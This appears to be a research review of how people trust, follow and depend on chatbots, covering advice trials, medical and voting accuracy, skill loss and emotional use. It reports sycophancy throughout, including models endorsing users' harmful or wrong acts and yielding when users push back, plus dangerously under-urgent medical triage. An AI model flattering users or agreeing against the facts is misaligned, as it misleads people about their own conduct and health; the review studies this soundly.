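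Companies can make a chatbot both kind and accurate. *FIGS* (2026) tested different standing instructions on four recent models. Instructions to use a neutral, factual tone reduced sycophancy the most, but the models then often failed to acknowledge what users had told them about themselves. Instructions that kept the rules about holding a position but asked for warmth in proportion to the situation avoided this problem almost entirely. They also cut sycophancy from 27 to 8 per cent in GPT-6 Astra and from 64 to 25 per cent in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

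None of these tests of warm models measured whether people believed the errors. Warmth could be doubly risky if it makes people trust a chatbot more and also makes the chatbot wrong more often, but that conclusion combines two separate lines of research. To test it, an experiment would have to show people actual mistakes from warm and neutral models and measure which ones they accept.

### Low trust and heavy use

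About half of American adults use chatbots, yet surveys find widespread distrust of AI. A partial explanation is that "trust in AI" can mean several things. Fabes and colleagues describe an older theory that trust in a machine depends on what it does, how it works and why it was made. Surveys get different answers depending on which of these they ask about. In the table, the American figures come from Gottfried and colleagues and the British ones from Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*.

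| Question | Country | Result | Object of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will companies develop and use AI responsibly? | US | About 60% not confident | The makers' conduct |
| Will the government regulate AI effectively? | US | 67% have little or no confidence | Outside control |
| How will AI affect the security of personal information? | US | About 70% expect it to be less secure | Handling of data |
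| Do you trust language models for health information? | UK | 67% do | Competence at a task |
| Do you trust them for advice on personal relationships? | UK | 38% do | Judgement in a personal matter |

Someone can believe, without contradiction, that a chatbot gives good answers about back pain and that the company behind it is careless with data. The American questions in the table are about institutions and consequences, so a person could answer all three pessimistically without having any view on how often ChatGPT is right. On practical effects, 30 per cent of adults in the same survey said chatbots make them more productive, and only 5 per cent said chatbots make them less productive.

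The people who use chatbots and the people who distrust government or companies on AI could also be partly different. If 49 per cent of adults use chatbots and 67 per cent have little faith in the government to regulate AI, the overlap could be as small as 16 per cent of adults. For distrust of companies, it could be as small as about 9 per cent. Many non-users also doubt chatbots themselves and stay away partly for that reason.

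But this cannot be the whole explanation, because young adults use chatbots the most even though they are pessimistic about AI. By the same arithmetic, at least 15 per cent of Americans under 30 both use chatbots and expect AI to harm society, and the true share is probably much higher.

Many uses require little trust. People who have ChatGPT edit an email can tell whether it sounds better, and someone who wants ideas for a birthday present can ignore the bad ones. Asking about a drug dose takes more trust, unless the person plans to check the answer.

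Asking people only whether they trust a system may miss changes in how much they believe its answers. In the 2024 experiment by Cohn and colleagues, adding a voice made individual answers seem more accurate but did not change how trustworthy people said the system was.

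## Asking for life advice and acting on it

What people do after talking to an AI is another sign of whether they believed what it said. Personal advice is a hard test because people can't look up whether to leave a job or apologise to a sister, and they have to live with the result.

### What people ask about

Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 UK adults online in December 2025. Among those who used a chatbot at least once a week, 31 per cent used it at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems or getting help with important decisions. Twelve per cent did so very often, and 45 per cent never did. Women and younger people were more likely to do it, but having a degree made no clear difference. Most of this probably happens in writing, since 87 per cent of weekly users mainly got written replies and 1 per cent mainly got spoken ones.

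Weekly users were about two-thirds of the sample, so roughly one respondent in five had used a chatbot this way. The national share is probably lower. In this sample 93 per cent had tried a chatbot, whereas a survey by DSIT, the UK government's technology department, found that 59 per cent of adults had used generative AI in the past three months. The questions differ, but the size of the gap suggests that the online panel overrepresented keen users.

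Advice makes up a much smaller share of what people send. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. According to an automatic classifier, users asked what to do in their own lives in 6 per cent of them. In Chatterji and colleagues' sample of ChatGPT messages, relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9 per cent.

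These figures are compatible because the survey counts people and the companies count conversations or messages. Someone who opens a chatbot 50 times a month and asks for advice twice counts as an advice-seeker in the survey, but advice makes up only 4 per cent of their conversations. The ChatGPT figure also leaves out a good deal of advice because, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*, OpenAI counts health advice under practical guidance.

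OpenAI classed nearly half of messages as "asking" and concluded that people value ChatGPT "most as an advisor", according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. But OpenAI defines asking as seeking information or advice, so the category includes factual questions, such as what the capital of Peru is, as well as questions about a divorce.

Health is the most common subject. It made up 27 per cent of the guidance conversations in Anthropic's data, compared with 26 per cent for careers, 12 per cent for relationships and 11 per cent for personal finance. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of people's real ChatGPT histories, also found that people treated it as an adviser most often on health, followed by money. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence* (2026) reports that health and wellness was also the main theme of personal use in India, Nigeria,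 Brazil and Pakistan. Some of the questions people asked Claude carried high stakes, including those about medicine doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt.

### Why people ask a chatbot

Lawyers, therapists and financial advisers charge for their time and have waiting lists, while a chatbot is free or cheap and answers at any hour. Some people told Claude that they were using AI because they could not afford or reach a professional, though Anthropic does not say how many. In the DSIT survey, people named easier access to information or advice most often as a benefit of AI (47 per cent), but 74 per cent worried that the information might be inaccurate.

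People with no professional to turn to may otherwise ask an online forum, and chatbots compare well with those. *When AI Gives Advice* describes two studies, with 210 participants in total, in which experts compared chatbots' advice on well-being with the top-voted advice on Reddit. They ranked the chatbots' advice higher overall and rated it more effective and warmer. The experts judged the advice by reading it, and the studies didn't test what happened when people followed it.

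A chatbot is also outside the user's social circle. A man who has hidden a gambling debt from his wife can ask it what to do without wondering what a friend will think of him, or whom the friend will tell. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people disclosed more to AI than to other people. But what they disclose may not stay private. ITPro reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman has warned people not to treat ChatGPT as a therapist, because the law does not protect what they tell it in the way it protects what they tell a therapist.

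Most people do not regard chatbots as the best source of advice. In the UK survey, 67 per cent trusted chatbots on health, while 97 per cent trusted experts at least somewhat. On relationships, 38 per cent trusted chatbots, compared with 78 per cent for experts and 90 per cent for friends and family. Many people probably use a chatbot for a second opinion. In 22 per cent of the guidance conversations at Anthropic, people mentioned having sought help elsewhere, and others may have done so without mentioning it.

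### The UK advice trial

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, began a randomised trial to measure how often people act on a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports the results for 2,302 UK adults. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it, such as "Do you often feel tired?" or "Are you overdue for promotion?" The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

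In eight of the groups, people discussed a personal problem. The eight covered every combination of three settings:

- GPT-4o had either brief safety instructions or detailed ones based on good professional practice.
- It had to suggest specific, practical steps, or it could give any kind of advice.
- It either had or lacked personal information, such as the person's age and questionnaire answers.

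The ninth group, the control, talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, 95 per cent of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

| Group | Reported following the advice (%) |
|---|---|
| Control (hobbies) | 59.5 |
| All eight advice groups | 75.6 |
| Advice groups without personal information | 73.6 |
| Advice groups with personal information | 77.7 |
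| Advice groups, people with the most severe problems | 62 |

The study relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice. Someone told to go to bed earlier could honestly answer yes after doing so twice, and so could someone who changed careers. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have misremembered, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. But the control group had the same reasons to exaggerate, so if a wish to please fully explained the results, the two rates should have been about the same.

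The gap of 16 percentage points is still hard to interpret because the groups received different advice. Someone who has just described weeks of bad sleep has more reason to act on a suggestion than someone who has heard about a new board game. The gap shows that people act more on advice about their problems than about their hobbies, but we can't tell from it whether a chatbot is more influential than a friend or a leaflet.

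There was also no group without a chatbot, so we cannot tell how many people would have done the same thing anyway. If 50 of every 100 tired people would have started going to bed earlier that month without any advice, all 50 would still count as having followed it.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by having people make a real donation decision after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants found the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots gave more facts and reasons. Yet donation decisions did not differ between the three groups. Giving to charity is unlike dealing with one's own insomnia, and the averages could match even if advice led some people to give more and others less. Still, the result is a good reason not to read 75.6 per cent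 as the share of people whose behaviour a chatbot changed.

Personal information was the only setting that clearly changed how many people followed GPT-4o's advice. It raised the rate by about 4 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 points. Luettgau and colleagues suspect the effect would be larger in products that remember months of conversations. Asking GPT-4o for specific steps made no clear difference, and neither did the detailed safety instructions.

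### Serious problems and high stakes

Participants were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems. They were least likely to follow it for the most severe problems, but the rate was still 62 per cent. The researchers also had a language model rate the stakes of the advice by how much time it would take, how much it would change and how hard it would be to undo. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60 per cent of the time, and not clearly less often than low-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not rely on a chatbot less when the stakes are higher, and that developers should therefore build in strong safeguards.

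The case for safeguards is sound, but the finding is less alarming than it may seem. The trial did not measure whether people checked the advice, and people who check high-stakes advice and find it good will still follow it.

As far as the researchers could tell, very little of the advice was harmful. A second model, trained on examples that doctors, counsellors and career coaches had graded, screened every reply and replaced any it flagged as harmful. When the researchers reviewed the flagged replies, they judged 0.09 per cent of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these. At that rate, a million similar conversations would expose about 9,600 people. The professionals often disagreed about what counted as harmful, so these numbers are rough.

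Because of the filter, the trial doesn't show what people do with harmful advice. They might reject it as obviously bad, or follow it about as often as other advice. The researchers had also told participants to treat the advice with caution, and most of the problems were not crises. We therefore can't apply the 62 per cent figure to someone who is suicidal or having a psychotic episode.

### No lasting gain in well-being

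The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, relationships and work into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby, as might be expected after 20 minutes on an unpleasant subject. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People in the advice groups were also no more likely to say that the advice they followed had made them feel better.

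Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. But the same was true in the hobby group, where the link was if anything stronger. People who are ready to make changes in their lives may both follow suggestions and start to feel better, whatever the chatbot talks about.

Averages could hide harm to a few people, so Luettgau and colleagues also counted those whose scores on short tests for depression and anxiety had become markedly worse. They made up about 6 to 8 per cent of every group, including the control. Every group used a chatbot, so we don't know whether that is more or less than usual.

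A single conversation is also a small intervention, and one session with a human counsellor might not produce a measurable change three weeks later either. People seek advice for reasons other than well-being, too. Someone who learns how to ask for a pay rise may be glad of the advice without scoring any higher on a mood questionnaire.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

A chatbot's advice can pass a safety filter and still be poor because it is what the user wants to hear. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, is a particular risk when someone asks about a quarrel, because the chatbot gets only one side.

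Cheng and colleagues measured how often AI models endorse what users have done or plan to do, in a study first posted in October 2025 and published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave three sets of questions to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. In one case, someone asked whether it had been wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered that the user's "intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", The Decoder reported.

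The published summary states that AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. That sounds like a relative increase, but it appears to be the average of three results in percentage points:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher.
- On 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author in 51 per cent of cases.
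- On 6,560 descriptions of harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, the models' endorsement rate was 47 per cent.

The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts that the community had condemned. Any individual would sometimes disagree with the community and so score above zero. Cheng and colleagues report that the result holds when they use paid online workers as the standard instead.

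The other two rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model took a clear side in 1,432 of the 6,560 cases involving harmful acts. If it endorsed 47 per cent of those, it endorsed about one in ten of all the harmful acts, which is still far too many.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour (the sycophantic version) or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The table shows how much the average answers of people who got the sycophantic version differed from those of people who got the critical one, on a scale from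 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant steps such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had used the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had used the sycophantic one. This may be partly because sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

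In the first experiment, a warm, human-sounding tone did not affect how much people changed their minds. In the second, people who believed another person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed it came from AI, but it influenced both groups equally. Telling users that they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them from flattery.

People also rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the chatbot 6 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their view. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies therefore have little reason to fix sycophancy.

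The experiments compared agreement with disapproval, with no neutral version. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people tended to read them as approval. If people would have scored 4 for being in the right without any advice, a one-point gap could mean that flattery raised the score to 5 or that criticism lowered it to 3. In the third experiment, nobody established who had been at fault, and persuading a mistreated person to apologise is also bad advice.

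### A comparison with no chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included the missing comparison. In the study, 1,510 American adults each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as deciding how much of three dollars to send to a stranger or how much money to invest. People first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided at once or first talked for about three minutes to a chatbot running GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

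The chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning, and it flattered more than it criticised in every task. Yet users who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had talked to nobody, which suggests that the advice did not harden their views. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite.

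A likely explanation is that even a biased adviser mentions things people hadn't thought of. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the chatbot made people slightly more accurate. Sycophancy still did some damage, because a version told to be more supportive lost the benefit and left people about as far apart as if they hadn't talked to it.

This doesn't refute Cheng and colleagues, because a chatbot can know less of what matters in a quarrel than in an investment. It can explain the risks of shares to someone eager to buy them, but in a quarrel the user may most need the other person's side of the story, which the chatbot hasn't heard. People also have more pride at stake when the question is whether they behaved badly.

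The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why they seem to disagree about what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than one that already agreed with them most of the time, while Cheng and colleagues' participants were comparing agreement with criticism. People may like a chatbot to agree with them without wanting it to flatter them heavily. If so, companies would have less commercial reason to make chatbots ever more flattering, but little reason to make them blunt.

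### Sycophancy in newer models

Most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. In spring 2026, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent of real conversations in which users asked for guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. In some cases, Claude agreed that the other person was to blame when it had only the user's account. In others, it helped users see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness.

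Users argued back more often about relationships than about other topics, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did (18 per cent of conversations against 9). Anthropic trained its next models on invented relationship problems that reproduced this pressure. It then tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had given in, with another Claude model as the grader. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement.

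Reducing flattery does not guarantee better advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, the experts preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

Anthropic's more recent figures are lower still. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports averages of 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.60 for Opus 5.5 on an automated scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. But that scale measures unprompted praise, agreement and apology, so it may miss a chatbot that gives in when the user objects.

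## Relying on answers without checking them

Many of the questions people ask chatbots have answers they could check, such as whether a headache needs an ambulance or when voter registration closes. Researchers can count how often people accept wrong answers to these questions. They can't do this for questions such as whether to apologise to a sister, which have no answer to look up.

### Measuring overreliance

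The basic measure is the share of wrong answers that a person accepts. By itself it can mislead, because someone who rejected every answer would get a perfect score of zero. It therefore needs to be paired with the share of right answers that the person rejects.

Suppose a woman answers 100 yes-or-no questions by herself, then answers them again after seeing a chatbot's answers, 80 of which are right.

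| Chatbot's answer | Her first answer | Questions | Final answer matches the chatbot's | Final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **84** | **80** |

She accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers (60 per cent) and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones (10 per cent). The chatbot raises her score from 72 to 80, but she would also have scored 80 by copying every answer, so her effort to decide when to disagree did not improve her score.

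In eight of the 12 cases, she had already made the same mistake in her first answer, so the chatbot misled her in only four. A researcher who saw only her final answers might blame the chatbot for all 12.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes an experiment in which people first decided whether two faces belonged to the same person, then saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted them. Committing to an answer first may make people slower to give it up, so experiments like this could underestimate overreliance among people who open ChatGPT before they have thought about the question.

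### The Oxford medical study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The Oxford-led team worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any other source they liked. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what they would do, such as see a GP or go to hospital.

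When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent.

Most of the control group used a search engine. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, people who searched online identified the problem more than 40 per cent of the time, which was statistically significantly more often than the chatbot users. The chatbot users did no better than the control group at deciding what to do next. The team writes in its summary that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment", which fits the results on identifying the problem better than those on deciding what to do.

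Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, name three causes of failure, one of which is that people often didn't know what to tell the chatbot. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often left out facts or got them wrong, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News that people tend to give information bit by bit, whereas the models working alone were given all of it at the start.

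Another cause was that small differences in wording led to very different answers. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised getting medical help at once. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, which could be fatal for someone with a bleed.

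The difference in wording mattered, however, because a severe headache that comes on suddenly is a well-known warning sign of this kind of bleed. A doctor who heard only about a terrible headache would probably ask how quickly it had started, and GPT-4o could have replied with the same question.

The third cause is that chatbots often mixed good and bad advice, and people struggled to tell them apart. A much smaller study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), found a similar problem. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave to patients' questions. The physicians rated some chatbots clearly higher than others, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably. Among ChatGPT's answers, those the physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

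Overreliance explains only part of the Oxford result. Some participants made the opposite mistake and ignored a correct diagnosis, while others never got one because they had left out information. Always following the models' advice would not have been safe either, because they recommended the wrong course of action in more than four in ten cases even when given the full scenario.

### Newer medical tests

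The Oxford team used models that were among the best available in late 2024. Today's models know more medicine, but Mahdi argues that the models' medical knowledge was not the problem. If he is right, better models will help the public only if they are also better at getting the facts from people.

Doctors take a history by asking about the symptoms and how they developed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone was the one they eventually accepted.

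*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot suggests diagnoses more accurately when it asks questions first. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app discussed their symptoms with one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. For participants who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the researchers checked whether that diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five.

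The four interviewing versions were on average about 28 per cent more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Accuracy was 78 per cent with standard questions from medical training and 72 per cent with questions the AI chose itself, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI also did better than doctors who read the same conversations, though the doctors could not ask their own questions.

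This supports the Oxford team's view that missing information was a large part of the problem. But Breda and colleagues, who work for Google, scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not what people decided to do. A person who gets a correct list of five conditions may still pick the wrong one, or stay at home when they should go to hospital. The version that let users lead ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model.

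Newer models are still worse at gathering facts than at interpreting them. *Hx2Dx* (2026) tested seven models on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Models that did well with the complete case lost much of their accuracy when they had to question the patient and choose the tests themselves. They recovered much of it when someone else asked the right questions.

A product made for health questions can also misjudge urgency even when it has the facts. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52 per cent of emergencies. Some of these cases involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

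None of these newer tests repeats the Oxford comparison between people who use a chatbot and people who search online. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial with 6,360 people that ended in July 2025, makes a similar comparison, but its registry entry gives no results. It is therefore still unclear whether a current chatbot would help the public make better medical decisions than a search engine would.

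### Wrong answers about voting

Voting rules are much easier to check than a diagnosis because election offices publish them. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, on common voter questions, which a research firm took word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 per cent of the answers given in October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

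Many of these errors would do no harm, but the non-profit judged that 5.9 per cent of the answers across the seven products could cause someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. No voters took part in the test, so we don't know how many people would have checked the answers or whether anyone lost a vote.

Voters may have no chance to correct such a mistake. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that voting rules differ between states and counties and change with every election. An answer that is correct for last year or for a neighboring state can send someone to the wrong polling place, and they may not find out until they arrive.

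The test also covered questions about the candidates in 63 close races. Gardner reports that 5.1 per cent of answers across all questions contained at least one clear factual error, and that Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of those errors. The error rate varied more by product than by question.

OpenAI had announced a remedy before the test. According to Anchor Change's *voters are using ai to fact check*, the company planned that from autumn 2026 ChatGPT would use information on registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an outside organisation. This may help explain why ChatGPT made fewer errors than Claude and Copilot, but the test did not examine the cause.

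Spanish speakers had more trouble getting answers and checking them. When the researchers asked in Spanish about voting, 32 per cent of the responses were refusals, error messages or blanks, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English. Only 15 per cent of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

### Checking by voice and by text

People who hear answers may check them less often than people who read them, because spoken answers are harder to check, but none of these studies compared the two groups.

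In a 2024 experiment by Cohn and colleagues, the closest evidence available, hearing the answers did not change how likely people said they were to check them elsewhere. But participants could also read the answers, and many people who intend to check something never do. A direct test would put the same errors into spoken and written answers, let people use the chatbot as they normally would, and record who looked anything up.

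### Loss of practice

Accurate answers can also leave people worse off if they needed practice solving the problems themselves. A student who has a chatbot solve every algebra problem may hand in perfect homework and then fail the exam, even after checking every answer.

To measure this kind of overreliance, researchers have to test people without AI. They can have one group practise with AI and another without it, then give both groups the same test. If people could use AI during the test, a high score might show only that the AI is good at the task.

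Two randomised trials tested medical students while they had access to AI, and the results differed sharply. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students diagnosed cases with a language model and 34 without one. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, their odds of being right were seven times as high, with a plausible range of about four to 14.

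The gap was widest for granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels. Eighty-five per cent of the students with AI identified it, and none of those without AI did. AI help is especially valuable when students don't recognise a disease, but they would also struggle to notice if the AI were wrong.

*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* reports a small pilot in which teams of students handled simulated emergencies. Teams with access to a language model were no faster or more accurate than teams without it. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with AI chose a wrong answer. Teams with AI often stopped to read the model's answers and relied on them to make decisions, and they scored lower on teamwork. The researchers suspect that badly worded requests contributed to the results, and some of the model's answers seemed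 to contain errors, particularly in Finnish.

Much of the difference may come from the tasks. A puzzling diagnosis depends heavily on knowledge, which a language model has in abundance, while an emergency team has to make quick decisions together. In the pilot, reading the model's answers also replaced some of the discussion that such exercises are meant to train, which suggests how people could lose practice. But the better diagnoses and poorer teamwork don't show how well these students would later work without AI.

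### Young adults' accounts of dependence

Many young people believe they are losing skills to AI. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) collected written accounts from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a general-purpose chatbot at least weekly. About a quarter (74) agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. Others described someone they knew.

One programmer used AI to write large parts of their code, spent more time reviewing than writing, and felt their skills "begin to atrophy". Another participant depended completely on AI to pass a maths class. A third got better grades but learned less. Some could not start a project or make a decision without first asking a chatbot. One used it to "double check" things for reassurance, although the usual advice is for people to check the chatbot's answers.

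Loss of confidence was a common theme. One participant knew they could learn new things without a chatbot but found it "much more intimidating" to try. Someone in this position may turn to the chatbot more often and get less practice, whether or not their skills have declined.

The participants also answered items from existing questionnaires on AI dependence and problematic use. The 74 who called themselves dependent scored higher than the others on several items, but on average they disagreed with the statements meant to identify dependence. Both groups' typical response to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the strongest disagreement available. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for anything like companionship.

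Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires leave out much of what young adults mean by dependence. Many of the items came from research on addiction and emotional attachment, so they cover distress when the chatbot is unavailable or being unable to bear its loss. Young adults' own accounts were more often about turning to a chatbot first for everything, handing over learning and decisions, and doubting their own ability. Someone could do all of this without feeling any affection for the chatbot.

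Another possibility is that people use the word "dependent" loosely, as when someone says they depend on their car. They could then call themselves dependent and still truthfully reject the statements in the questionnaire. The accounts suggest that at least some participants meant something more serious, but we can't tell how many did from the fact that 74 people agreed with one statement.

People who called themselves dependent on chatbots differed from those who didn't more in how often they used them than in how long each session lasted. The dependent group typically used a chatbot several times a day, and the other group several times a week. The researchers counted only large differences between the groups, so longer sessions could still be less strongly linked to dependence. People may also have called themselves dependent partly because they used chatbots often.

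The participants came from a newsletter for interns and a website that pays people to take surveys, and all of them already used chatbots every week, so the study cannot show how common dependence is among young adults. It also did not measure anyone's skills, though Milton and colleagues cite other research that links AI use to poorer learning and less critical thinking, which makes the participants' fears plausible. To find out whether the programmer's skills have declined, researchers would have to compare code the programmer wrote without help before and after beginning to rely on AI.

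## Emotional support, companionship and loneliness

Most of the young adults who called themselves dependent on chatbots meant that they relied on them for coursework and decisions. Other people use chatbots because they are upset or want company. Estimates of how common this is range from one in fifty to one in three, largely because they measure different things.

### How common emotional use is

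| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection | Chatterji and colleagues |
| About 10% | US adults who use chatbots for emotional support | Pew Research Center, 2026 |
| 33% | UK adults who used AI for emotional support in the past year | UK AI Security Institute |
| 8% | UK adults who do so weekly | UK AI Security Institute |
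| 4% | UK adults who do so daily | UK AI Security Institute |

The 1.9 per cent is a share of messages, not people, so it can be low even if many users occasionally bring up a personal problem.

Sorting messages by topic also misses some emotional support, because it often comes up in the middle of another task. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a worker who asks for help with a tense email to a colleague and ends up venting about that colleague. A classifier could reasonably label that conversation as writing. The paper puts emotional support at about 3 per cent of conversations with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

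Pew's figure is a share of all adults, half of whom don't use chatbots. It works out to about one in five chatbot users, close to the 25 per cent of US users in a national survey that Shi and colleagues cite.

The three UK figures come from the same sample, but the yearly figure is about eight times the daily one. Someone who turned to ChatGPT for emotional support once in the past year counts towards the 33 per cent. That person might say no if asked whether they use chatbots for emotional support, which could explain much of the gap between the UK figure of a third and the US figure of a tenth. The daily figure of 4 per cent is the most relevant to concerns about emotional dependence, though talking to a chatbot every day doesn't make a person dependent on it.

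The same people can describe their use of a chatbot very differently depending on the question. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8 per cent chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51 per cent used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship with the chatbot in their own words. Some of these people may have been describing a character in a story they were acting out, and others may not have wanted to choose an answer that made them sound lonely.

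Good figures for teenagers are scarcer. In a survey of 1,060 teenagers cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 12 per cent had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. CNIL (2026), the French data protection authority, reports that among young people who use AI every day for personal or intimate problems, 77 per cent consider it a friend and 70 per cent a therapist, compared with 36 and 31 per cent of those who do so only occasionally. CNIL's figures appear to come from Ipsos bva's *Les jeunes et l'IA* (2026), a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Many of the respondents were therefore adults.

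### Relief after a single conversation

Loneliness is the gap between the company people want and the company they have, so someone with a full diary can still be lonely. According to Crédoc, a French research centre, 23 per cent of people under 40 in France use AI as psychological support, a friend or a romantic partner. These users have busier social lives than average but still feel lonely.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot can make people less lonely. They randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in different ways. Before and after, they measured each person's loneliness on a scale from 0 to 100, using three questions about things like feeling left out.

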